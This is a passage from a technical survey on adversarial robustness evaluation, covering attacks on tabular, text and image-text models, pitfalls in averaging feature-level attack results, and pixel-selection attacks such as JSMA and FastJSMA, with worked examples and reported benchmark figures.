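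The lower figure understates the model's weakness because the repair came after the attack had finished and could undo a successful change. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2% of the answers while respecting the specified constraints. The attacks did not share a fixed budget, so comparing their rates is not a fair way to rank them, but the gap shows that the repaired attack missed many valid adversarial examples.

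Silva and colleagues also combine several attacks into a robustness score out of 100, which gives little weight to invalid or distant examples. The model's worst-case score was 13 with attacks suited to tables and 73 with unconstrained attacks. The second score is high because the unconstrained attacks produced almost no usable examples.

#### Enforcing the constraints during the attack

Simonetto and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to tables. Their version, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss when an input breaks a constraint. After each step, it also recalculates any column that the others determine, such as a total. The researchers count an invalid example as a failed attack. On credit data, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an earlier constrained version of PGD left one network's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%.

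On a dataset of botnet traffic with 360 constraints, CAPGD found no adversarial examples for any of five networks. A slower search that mutates and selects candidate inputs, without using gradients, reduced the accuracy of one network, TabNet, from 96.1% to 0%. With ten times as many iterations, the search also reduced two more networks to 0%, while the other two withstood it. Testing with gradients alone would have missed all three failures. Simonetto and colleagues recommend running CAPGD first and then the search only on inputs that survive. This combination took as little as a fifth of the time of the search alone.

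Their accuracies cover only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. A model that put every input in that class would score 100% under any attack. After adversarial training, TabNet classified 99.5% of phishing addresses correctly before the attack and 91.8% after it. Without its accuracy on legitimate addresses, a reader cannot tell whether it had become robust or was just labelling most addresses as phishing.

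#### When the attack ignores the constraints

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let the attack change any column. They attacked models that classify network traffic, using budgets from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate it, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation, and tested the altered inputs on the original.

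Nassiri and colleagues also tested each model with uniform random noise under the same perturbation budget, a control that other tests on tables could easily include. PGD changed more answers than noise in most settings, so the models were vulnerable to the direction of PGD's changes as well as to disturbance in general. The researchers interpret the result as a weakness in the model's input space, since the altered numbers might not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. The malware transfer study by Alevcan and colleagues has the same limitation.

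### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on eleven datasets, three with both numbers and categories and eight with numbers only. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, with Gaussian noise as a baseline. The benchmark tested them on logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) and two transformers designed for tables. It used min-max scaling, one-hot encoding for categories and attack budgets from 0.01 to 1.

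Its success rate counts every wrong answer over all test inputs. Logistic regression had 63.66% accuracy on the Higgs physics dataset, which means a success rate of 36% before any attack. Four other measures describe how noticeable the changes are:

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Proximity | The ℓ2 length of the change |
| Sparsity | How many features changed |
| Deviation | The share of adversarial examples that are outliers, given how the columns vary together |
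| Sensitivity | The sum of each feature's change divided by its standard deviation |

FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD had similar success rates on most numerical datasets. At a given budget, they were generally more successful than DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but they also made larger changes. On Adult, a census dataset, nearly all their examples were outliers, compared with 20–46% for DeepFool and 14–34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. This is partly because DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, while FGSM uses the whole budget even when a smaller change would work. These measures are also purely statistical, so they don't show what a person checking the records would notice.

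#### Did PGD really attack the categories?

On the neural networks, PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns, while FGSM and the basic iterative method changed almost none. He and colleagues conclude that PGD's projection helps it move through categorical data. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation, because it shifts every column up or down, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 cancels about half of those shifts. A signed step does not move a column whose gradient is zero, so the near-zero rate for FGSM suggests that no gradient reached the categories.

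The distances fit this explanation. PGD changed the Adult data by an average ℓ2 distance of 4.42 against the multilayer perceptron. The benchmark's standard budget of 0.3 allows at most 0.3 × √105, or 3.07, for 105 columns, so the attack must have used a larger budget. An appendix lists a budget of 1 for this case. At that budget, the random start alone would move the 99 one-hot columns by about 4.06, so most of the distance was probably noise.

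#### A success rate that fell as the budget grew

Against one transformer on the MiniBooNE physics dataset, the basic iterative method's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% at the highest budgets, which means the attack was missing adversarial examples. The drop disappeared when He et al. cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

### Text: embeddings and tokens

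A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Tokens are discrete, with no values between them, so there is no gradient with respect to the choice of token. FGSM can instead use the gradient with respect to the embedding, and *PerturbScore* (2023) gives the formula for this.

A perturbed embedding rarely corresponds to a word. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1.0, 0.2) and that of "fine" is (0.7, 0.5). An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 might move "good" to (0.9, 0.3), which matches no token. The nearest token is still "good", so converting the point back to text restores the original sentence and removes the perturbation. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more empty space between tokens.

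Researchers have tried to bring changed embeddings closer to real text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the change to directions that lead towards existing words, although a short step may still end between words. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, convert the changed embedding back into text. The tester then has to run the classifier again on that text, because the conversion can undo the misclassification.

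Token substitution avoids the problem by choosing among real words or characters. Its budget is usually a maximum number of edits, and the tester also has to check that the edited text keeps its meaning and label. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) describes a similar choice for graphs, where an attack can change embeddings or add and delete nodes.

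A successful embedding attack shows that the layers after the lookup are sensitive to small changes, but not that any text would cause the error. Even a proof that no such attack exists would cover only the substitutes inside the budget. In the example, "fine" is 0.3 away from "good" in the ℓ∞ norm, so a test with a budget of 0.1 does not cover swapping them.

Substitution tests can also be too weak. *Evasion Attacks* tested a spam classifier with 98.75% accuracy by swapping characters, inserting extra spaces and adding a harmless closing phrase to messages. None of the spam messages shown in the paper was reclassified as "not spam". The accuracy of the same paper's MNIST classifier fell from 98.63% to 32.47% under PGD at a budget of 0.15. The paper concludes that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data, but the comparison cannot show that the text classifier was more robust, because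 the text edits were fixed in advance and only the image attack was optimised.

### Models that take images and text

PGD applies directly to the image in a multimodal model, because pixel values can change by small amounts. The tester holds the text fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. CLIP, for example, converts an image and several captions into vectors, then chooses the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the image's.

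Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked CLIP by lowering the similarity between the image and its correct caption. This similarity can fall without causing an error. If it drops from 0.30 to 0.20 while the closest rival caption's similarity drops from 0.25 to 0.15, the model still chooses the correct caption. A loss based on the gap between the two similarities would avoid this weakness.

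#### Standard and differential attention

Takahashi and colleagues wanted to know whether a newer design, differential attention, makes models easier to attack. In a vision transformer, attention sets how much each patch of an image draws on the others. Differential attention computes two sets of these weights and subtracts λ times the second from the first, to cancel noise that they share. If the gradients of the two sets are g₁ and g₂, with an angle θ between them, then:

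‖g₁ − λg₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ cos θ

If the two gradients are equally long and λ has its usual starting value of 0.8, the combined gradient is 0.2 times as long as g₁ when they point the same way and 1.8 times as long when they point in opposite directions. Opposed gradients were common in the trained models. In a one-layer network for CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 succeeded 40.74% of the time when λ started at 0.5 and 84.98% of the time when it started at 0.8, while clean accuracy was similar.

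For four-layer networks on Tiny ImageNet, the comparison depends on the ℓ∞ budget. An attack succeeds here if it changes the model's answer in any way.

| Budget | Success rate, standard attention | Success rate, differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 18.66% | 23.64% |
| 1/255 | 23.09% | 28.22% |
| 2/255 | 38.57% | 38.66% |
| 4/255 | 64.90% | 63.18% |

On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 1/255, differential attention was more vulnerable than standard attention in shallow networks but less vulnerable in deep ones. At 4/255, attacks on both types of attention usually succeeded. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise cancellation that builds up over the layers. Their mathematical argument for a crossover does not work, so only the experiments support the reversal. The argument compares two bounds of the form aᴰ and bᴰ, where D is the number of layers. If a and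 b stay fixed, whichever bound is smaller at one layer is smaller at every depth.

For pretrained CLIP models, the differential version was consistently more vulnerable on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and slightly more vulnerable to PGD on ImageNet.

The main results average the success rate over several PGD runs instead of keeping the best run for each image, so the reported rates are too low. Takahashi and colleagues repeated the test with three random starts per image. Success rates rose, but differential attention remained at least as vulnerable overall and the effects of depth persisted, so the comparison between designs is better supported than the individual rates.

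### What to report for each kind of input

| Input | Facts to state |
|---|---|
| Table | The scaling method and the data used to set it; the budget in original units; which columns could change; the rules for categories and linked columns; whether invalid examples count as failures; clean accuracy for every class |
| Text | Whether the attack changed embeddings or tokens; the norm and budget, or the number of edits; how the tester checked meaning; whether the model also failed on the final text |
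| Image with text | Which input the attack changed; the exact captions or prompt; the image budget, and whether it applies before or after pixel scaling; the loss; the number of steps and restarts, and how the tester combined them |

For tables, text and multimodal models, evaluators should also report which inputs they included in the attack's success rate and how often random changes of the same size cause errors.

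## Why averaged results hide which features matter

A tester may want to know which features an attack relied on, as well as how many inputs survived it, for instance to decide which columns of a table to protect against tampering. Averaging the attack's change to each feature over the test set is a poor way to find out, because an FGSM change contains little information about a feature's importance and averaging removes some of that information.

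### The sign step discards the size of the gradient

In the logistic regression example, FGSM moved all four features by 0.2, although the first contributed twenty times as much to the fall in score as the fourth. FGSM uses only the sign of the input gradient, which discards this difference.

The cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the FGSM step is one measure of how much the sign removes. If none of the n entries is zero, it equals

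‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient is 1 when all the gradient's entries have the same size. For the four-feature example it is about 0.78, an angle of 38°. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) argues that this difference in direction can stop attacks from maximising the loss. Its corrected steps beat earlier transfer attacks on ordinary networks by 11.3% on average. In a white-box attack with an ℓ∞ budget, however, the sign step maximises the linear approximation of the loss, so the difference is a problem for interpreting the change rather than for making it. A single ℓ2 step is proportional to the gradient and would move the first feature in the example twenty times as far as the fourth.

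Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, show how unequally features can contribute in neural networks. They ran a noisy version of FGSM on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Getting the signs right for only the 30% of features with the largest gradients was enough to cause errors on about 70% of the images. Gradient sizes were also fairly concentrated, so a twentyfold difference may not be typical of pixels.

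Their own attack needs no gradient. It guesses a sign for every feature, then tries flipping all the signs, then each half, each quarter and so on, keeping each flip that raises the loss. It fooled an ordinary MNIST model in 12 queries on average. In 12 queries, it flips no block smaller than an eighth of the image, or 98 pixels, so it can succeed without showing which individual pixels mattered.

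### What the size of a PGD change means

PGD can change features by different amounts, because a feature may stop partway or reverse direction. Suppose PGD takes four steps of ε/4 from the original input. A feature whose gradient is 0.01 at every step moves the full distance ε, while one whose gradient alternates between 8 and −8 ends where it started. The size of the change therefore depends on how consistently the gradient keeps its sign, and a feature with a tiny effect can move further than one with a large effect. A random start adds to these differences, because a feature with no gradient stays at its random starting value.

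Longer PGD runs remove most of the differences in size between the changes to each feature. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD until it converged on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Most pixel values had changed by +ε or −ε, and results on ImageNet were similar. They then searched only among changes of exactly +ε or −ε, and on 100 images one version of this search reached a slightly higher loss than PGD. The result of a strong ℓ∞ attack may therefore show little more than the direction in which each feature changed.

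### Averaging the changes over many inputs

With a linear two-class model, FGSM pushes the classes in opposite directions. In the logistic regression example, it changes every positive input by (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) and every negative input by (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), apart from clipping. If the test set has equal numbers of both classes, the average signed change to every feature is zero. The average absolute change is 0.2 for every feature. Both averages would be the same if the first weight were 200 instead of 2.

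An unbalanced test set makes the averages look more informative, but their size comes from the class balance and not from the model's weights. If 70% of the inputs are positive, the average signed change has magnitude (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.08 for every feature.

Clipping can also create false differences between pixels. A pixel at the edge of an MNIST image is nearly always 0, so an attack can only raise it. If the gradient is positive on half the images, the average absolute change is about ε/2, while a mid-grey pixel would average ε. The difference comes from the pixel's original value and does not mean the model depends less on the edge.

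Averaging each class separately prevents changes from cancelling between classes, but it shows only the direction in which the attack tends to move each feature. In a deep network, the signs also vary within a class. If an attack raises a feature by ε on 60% of inputs and lowers it by ε on 40%, the average change is 0.2ε. This average measures how often the signs agree, so a feature with a weak but consistent effect will have a larger average than one with a strong effect whose sign varies.

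A better method is to average the absolute values of the gradients. For the logistic model, these averages are in the ratio 20:10:5:1, the same as the weights, whatever the class balance. Even this average can hide a feature that matters a great deal on a few inputs. Averaging the loss over a batch is different, since it only rescales each input's gradient.

### Equal averages, different errors

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and a test set has four inputs. The loss gradient for A is 8 on the first input and 0 on the others, and the loss gradient for B is 2 on all four. The perturbation budget is 0.1, the loss is linear over that distance, and a 0.5 rise in the loss causes an error.

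| Input | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Rise from A alone | Rise from B alone | Rise under FGSM | Error under FGSM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |

Features A and B have the same average gradient and cause the same average rise in the loss. But changing A alone makes the model misclassify the first input, while changing B alone causes no errors. FGSM changes both, and the model's robust accuracy is 75%. It would still be 75% if B had no effect or if A and B swapped roles, so it cannot show which feature matters.

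Ranking the features by average FGSM change would wrongly put B above A. FGSM does not change A on the three inputs where its gradient is zero, so A's average absolute change is 0.025, compared with 0.1 for B.

Which feature matters more also depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.25, changing B alone causes errors on all four inputs, while changing A alone still causes an error on only one. A defender should therefore protect A first if they expect small changes and B first if they expect large ones.

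*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting a robustness curve. For this example, the curve stays at 100% for budgets below 0.05, falls to 75% at 0.05, and falls to 0% at 0.25. It shows that one input is much weaker than the others, but not that A is the reason.

In a real model, even a single error can be hard to attribute to one feature, because the effect of changing one feature may depend on the others. Moon and colleagues give an example using the logistic loss and two equally weighted features, each either −1 or +1. Switching one feature to the harmful side raises the loss by 0.57 if the other has not been switched, and by 1.43 if it has. Anyone ranking features has to choose which comparison to use.

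### Comparing the changes with explanations

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) argue that an overall success rate can give a false sense of how effective an attack is. They checked each adversarial example separately to see whether the features the attack changed were the ones that caused the wrong answer.

The tests covered eight models and three datasets. The first dataset recorded the behaviour of 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, using 1,549 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program called a certain system function. The second, EMBER, is a public malware dataset with 2,351 features taken from program files without running them. The third was MNIST.

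The attacks were simpler than FGSM or PGD. For malware, they changed features step by step until the model labelled the program benign. On the behaviour data, they could only add behaviours, changing a 0 to a 1. For MNIST, they added random noise to the background of the image.

Amich and Eshete then computed attributions on each attacked input, using LIME for malware and SHAP for MNIST. Both methods give every feature a positive or negative score for a class. For a two-class model, they calculated the share of changed features whose score favoured the wrong class. For models with more classes, they averaged two shares, one for features that favour the wrong classes and one for features that count against the true class. They called an example "high-correlation" if the result was above 50%. They also recorded the share of changed features that still favoured the true class, and regarded these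 changes as mistakes by the attack.

The last column of the table gives the results of a second attack, which used attributions to choose the features to change.

| Data | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after attack | High-correlation examples | Changes favouring the true class | Accuracy after guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Multilayer perceptron | 96% | 6.05% | 34.56% | 32.96% | 0% |
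| Behaviour | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.75% | 34.96% | 38.92% | 0% |
| Behaviour | Random forest | 96% | 18.61% | 36.09% | 60.73% | 0% |
| Behaviour | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 66.85% | 37.86% | 1.41% |
| Behaviour | Extra trees | 96% | 16.27% | 33.41% | 54.62% | 0% |
| EMBER | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 97.3% | 56.06% | 95.03% | 7.47% | 27.16% |
| EMBER | Deep neural network | 93% | 12.08% | 96.72% | 4.89% | 11.7% |
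| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 44.31% | 49.40% | 24.67% |

On average, 55% of the examples were high-correlation, and 36% of the changes favoured the true class. The overall success rate did not show either of these figures. The attack did the most damage to the multilayer perceptron, where only about a third of the examples were high-correlation, and the least to LightGBM, where nearly all were.

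The 55% average hides a split between the two EMBER models, which score about 96%, and the other six, which average 42%. No model is within 10 points of 55%. The paper's formula counts only samples that fooled the model and divides by all attacked samples. But LightGBM still had 56% accuracy after the attack, so the attack cannot have fooled it on 95% of samples. The published rates probably use only the successful examples.

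#### Does a low correlation mean that the changes were useless?

An attribution describes how a feature's current value affects the answer, which can differ from the effect of changing that value. In the logistic regression example, the attacked input is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7), and its features contribute 0.2, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.07 to the score. The first and third features still favour the true class compared with a value of zero, so Amich and Eshete's measure counts two of the four changes as mistakes. Yet those two changes produced 0.50 of the 0.72 fall in the score, and the attack moved each feature as far as it could in the direction that lowers the score.

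This problem is less serious for the behaviour data. LIME compares a feature's value with zero, which was also its value before the attack, so the attribution approximately measures the effect of the change. Logistic regression would be a good check, because the sign of each weight shows exactly whether adding that behaviour helped the attack.

Amich and Eshete take a high share of mistakes as a sign that a model is robust, and call the random forest the most robust. But the first attack had already cut the random forest's accuracy to 18.61%, and the guided attack cut it to 0%. The share of mistakes seems to measure how wasteful the attack was rather than how well the model resisted it.

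The guided attack is the best evidence that feature-level information is useful. It changed only features that supported the correct answer, and it lowered accuracy on all eight models, by 13 points on average. The high-correlation rate also rose, from 55% to 81% on average, but this result is partly circular because attributions were used both to choose the changes and to evaluate them.

Attributions are not fully stable either, as SHAP scores for the same MNIST image differed by about 1% on average over 100 runs. The rates in the table should not be applied to FGSM, because its changes follow the gradient and will probably include fewer mistakes when the model is close to linear.

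### How much inputs differ

Vulnerability varies so much between inputs that a feature's average effect may describe few of them well. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured this variation on twelve MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each correctly classified image, they searched for what they call the critical ε, the largest ℓ∞ budget at which a verifier could prove that no allowed change would cause an error.

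For eleven of the networks, the critical ε values fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of unusually robust inputs. For example, if the median is 0.02 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, the critical ε values for the middle 95% of inputs range from about 0.0075 to 0.053, a sevenfold difference. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not fit a log-normal distribution.

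Robust accuracy measures only how many of these values are above the chosen budget. Bosman and colleagues point out that two networks can have the same robust accuracy even if most inputs barely pass on one and pass by a wide margin on the other.

An image that was hard to attack on one network was usually hard to attack on the others, though the correlation was weaker for test images than for training images. Some images needed a much larger change to fool one network than another, so vulnerability depends on both the input and the model. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found significant differences between classes in most of their MNIST tests, so an average over the whole test set can hide a class that is easier to attack.

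A tester can estimate this variation without a verifier by finding the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each input. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) did this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using FGSM and eight-step PGD. PGD succeeded at smaller budgets, but the two attacks gave similar rankings of the images, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.95. FGSM can therefore quickly find the weakest inputs on an ordinary network, even though it overestimates robust accuracy. On a network with misleading gradients, the FGSM ranking could be wrong.

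#### Errors with different causes

Adversarial examples also differ in what they exploit. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of changes. The first kind uses patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the class. The second kind, which they call adversarial bugs, exploits a quirk of one trained network.

To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. They measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images from the two classes. A result near 1 means the attack shifts the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would. A result near 0 means the attack barely affects the copies, which indicates a bug.

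Crawford and colleagues attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of targeted PGD. A sizeable share of the successful examples at small budgets were bugs. Most of those at larger budgets used predictive patterns. An adversarially trained network resisted bugs at small budgets, and attacks needed a budget of about 32/255 to change the predictive patterns enough to fool it.

Another experiment supports the distinction. It applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked at a budget of 16/255. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. Among examples designed not to transfer to other copies of the network, only 4% kept it, and 86% returned to the original class.

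Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, protected specifically against bugs. Two models with the same robust accuracy might therefore need different fixes.

### When averaging helps

Averaging can reveal important features if the values being averaged come from the same input. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used this idea to make adversarial examples that transfer better. Their attack works as follows:

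1. Make many copies of one image and randomly set some of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the values inside one of the network's middle layers.
3. Average these gradients, keeping their signs, and use the result as weights on the internal values.
4. Change the original image with small signed steps that lower the internal values with positive weights and raise those with negative weights.

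The copies still show the same object, so the gradients connected to it should mostly agree. Gradients that depend on fine details vary from copy to copy and tend to cancel, much like the random part of the gradient when an attacker averages over draws of a randomised defence.

The table shows the success rates of four attacks computed on Inception-ResNet-v2. The first raises the loss at the network's output. NRDM and FDA disturb a middle layer, as the new attack does, but unlike it they do not average gradients over copies.

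| Attack | On Inception-ResNet-v2 itself | On Inception v3 | On VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack with momentum | 99.3% | 60.2% | 46.9% |
| NRDM | 75.3% | 65.0% | 49.4% |
| FDA | 76.0% | 64.3% | 53.5% |
| Feature Importance-aware Attack | 89.2% | 81.1% | 71.4% |

The new attack transferred much better than the others, which supports the claim that its average finds features that several models rely on. However, the attacks also use different loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. On the network used to compute it, the new attack was 10 points weaker than the momentum attack. A white-box tester also needs to find weaknesses peculiar to one model, and averaging may remove some of them.

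The same cancellation is useful here because the signs differ between copies of one image mainly because of noise. It is harmful in the two-class example, where the signs differ because the attack has to push in opposite directions for different classes, and cancelling them removes the effect the tester wants to measure. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026) do so in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* when they average a feature's influence over the many outputs of a power-grid model. Otherwise, a feature that raises one generator's output and lowers another's could appear to have no effect.

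Absolute values do not help when the effect is concentrated in a few inputs, as it is for feature A. In that case, the tester should measure the effect on each input before counting the results. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) takes this approach with an attack that changes one feature per input. The attack records which feature it changed and how much worse the prediction became, and the study counts how often the attack chose each feature. The counts were less concentrated on a few features when the language model reasoned step by step. These counts may not apply to attacks that change several features together.

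In the four-input example, feature A alone causes one error at a budget of 0.1, and feature B alone causes none. At 0.25, A alone still causes one error, but B alone causes four. These counts also summarize the test set, but they show a difference between the features that the equal average gradients hid.

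## Measuring which features a model is vulnerable through

The harm an attacker can do through one feature depends on how steeply the model's output changes with it, how far the attacker can move it, and what happens to the other features at the same time. Different scores measure different combinations of these factors, so two reasonable rankings of the same features can differ.

### Sensitivity, importance and vulnerability

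Sensitivity is how fast the output changes as a feature changes, and a gradient measures it. Importance is how much a prediction relies on the feature's current value, compared with a baseline value. Vulnerability is how much harm an allowed change to the feature can do.

Suppose a model accepts an input when the score 4A + B + 0.5C − 1.4 is above zero. The input has A = 0.1, B = 0.9 and C = 0.7, so its score is 0.25 and the model correctly accepts it. An attacker can lower A by up to 0.05, B by up to 0.1 and C by up to 0.6. The table shows each feature's importance relative to a baseline of zero.

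| Feature | Sensitivity | Importance | Vulnerability (largest fall in score) | Score after the attack on this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

Each measure ranks a different feature first, and C is the only feature that can cause an error when changed alone. If the attacker could move every feature by the same amount, sensitivity and vulnerability would give the same ranking in this linear model. The vulnerability ranking therefore depends on the budget for each column, which depends on how the tester scaled the data.

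### Gradients for each input

The procedure that requires the least computation uses one backward pass per input. The tester stores the absolute gradients in a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, then multiplies each column by the change allowed for that feature. Each entry estimates how much changing one feature could increase the loss on one input. The tester keeps the whole table because averaging would hide rare large values.

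The choice of loss affects the result, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true class. With two classes, an input whose true class has a probability of 0.6 gets forty times the weight of one at 0.99, even if the logits respond equally to changes in both inputs. Using the gradient of the margin loss avoids this.

Gradients miss a feature that has no effect until it crosses a threshold, or until another feature has moved.

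### One feature at a time

A more direct test is to move one feature through its allowed range while holding the others fixed, and record the worst margin and whether the model made an error. Trying 20 values for each of 48 features takes 960 forward passes per input. The test can reveal thresholds that a gradient misses, and it works on decision trees.

If each prediction takes a lot of computation, a search can replace the grid. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* attacked a version of the language model Llama 2 that predicts a car's path from a text description of the traffic. The attack changed one measurement of a surrounding vehicle, such as its sideways speed. It searched for the change with differential evolution, which repeatedly mutates and combines candidates and keeps the most damaging. The error in predicted positions rose by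 29%, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for predicting lane changes fell by 12%.

#### Two features that are harmful only together

Suppose a model multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, and predicts the positive class when the product is above 0.5. Both features are 0, the true class is negative, and the attacker can raise each feature by up to 0.8.

| Change | Product | Error? |
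|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| x₁ to 0.8 | 0 | No |
| x₂ to 0.8 | 0 | No |
| Both to 0.8 | 0.64 | Yes |

Testing one feature at a time gives both features a score of zero. The gradient does too, because the slope for each feature equals the value of the other, which is zero. FGSM therefore does not move the input. PGD finds the error from most random starts, because once either feature is above zero, the other has a positive slope.

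*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a similar case, a small network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network's output rises from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43), but the slope is small wherever either input is near 0. The paper concludes that adversarial examples are harder to find in those flat regions. This conclusion is reasonable for small changes, but a larger change to both inputs can still cross the decision boundary.

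Testing every pair would catch this interaction, but 48 features form 1,128 pairs and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image form 306,936. Running PGD on all the features except one, leaving out each in turn, takes less computation. In the example, freezing either x₁ or x₂ prevents the error, so the attack has to change both.

Freezing has the opposite weakness. If an attacker can succeed through either of two features, freezing only one does not change robust accuracy because the attacker can still use the other. A single-feature test finds both features, so it makes sense to run both tests.

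### Attacks restricted to a few features

A tester who knows which features an attacker controls can restrict PGD to those features with a small change to the code. After the random start and after every step, the code resets all other features to their original values. Repeating the attack on different groups of features shows which groups make the model most vulnerable, but this can miss attacks that combine features from two groups.

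When the tester does not know which group of features to try, the attack can select the features. It then has a limit on how many features it changes, often called an ℓ0 budget, instead of a limit on the size of each change.

#### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) comes from the same 2015 paper as the AND network. The Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how each class's output changes with each feature. For an MNIST image and a chosen wrong class t, the attack works as follows:

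1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image, using the outputs just before softmax.
2. For each pair of pixels, add their two slopes for class t to get α. Add their slopes for all the other classes to get β.
3. Keep only pairs with α above zero and β below zero, so that brightening both pixels raises class t and lowers the other classes' total.
4. Choose the pair with the largest value of −αβ, set both pixels to their maximum, and remove them from the search.
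5. Repeat until the model predicts t or the attack has used its pixel budget.

The attack scores pairs of pixels because few single pixels pass both conditions in step 3. Suppose one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has slopes of −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it lowers the target. Adding their slopes gives α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair passes.

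The paper reports attacks on 30,000 digits, with each digit targeted at all nine wrong classes and at most 14.5% of its pixels changed. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkened pixels succeeded 64.7% of the time.

Results also varied by class. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were harder. Images of other digits were hardest to turn into a 1 or a 7.

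JSMA finds a set of pixels that is enough to cause an error, but not necessarily the smallest one, because the attack never reverses a choice. A pixel it leaves unchanged may also help cause an error in another combination. Because JSMA sets each chosen pixel to its maximum, its results are weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks that can change every pixel slightly.

#### FastJSMA

JSMA has to compare every pair of pixels across all the classes, which takes too much computation for large images. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients, one for lowering the current class's output and one for raising the outputs of the alternatives. The attack rescales and adds them, then changes the pixels with the highest combined scores. It also tries several likely wrong classes as targets. On the larger datasets, it tries roughly the square root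 of the total number of classes.

The comparison used ResNet-18 networks and untargeted attacks. Each attack could change 8 pixels of a CIFAR image or 196 pixels of an ImageNet image. The weighted version of JSMA gives less influence to classes with low probabilities.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Time per image (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 |
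| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 |
| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 8 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 |

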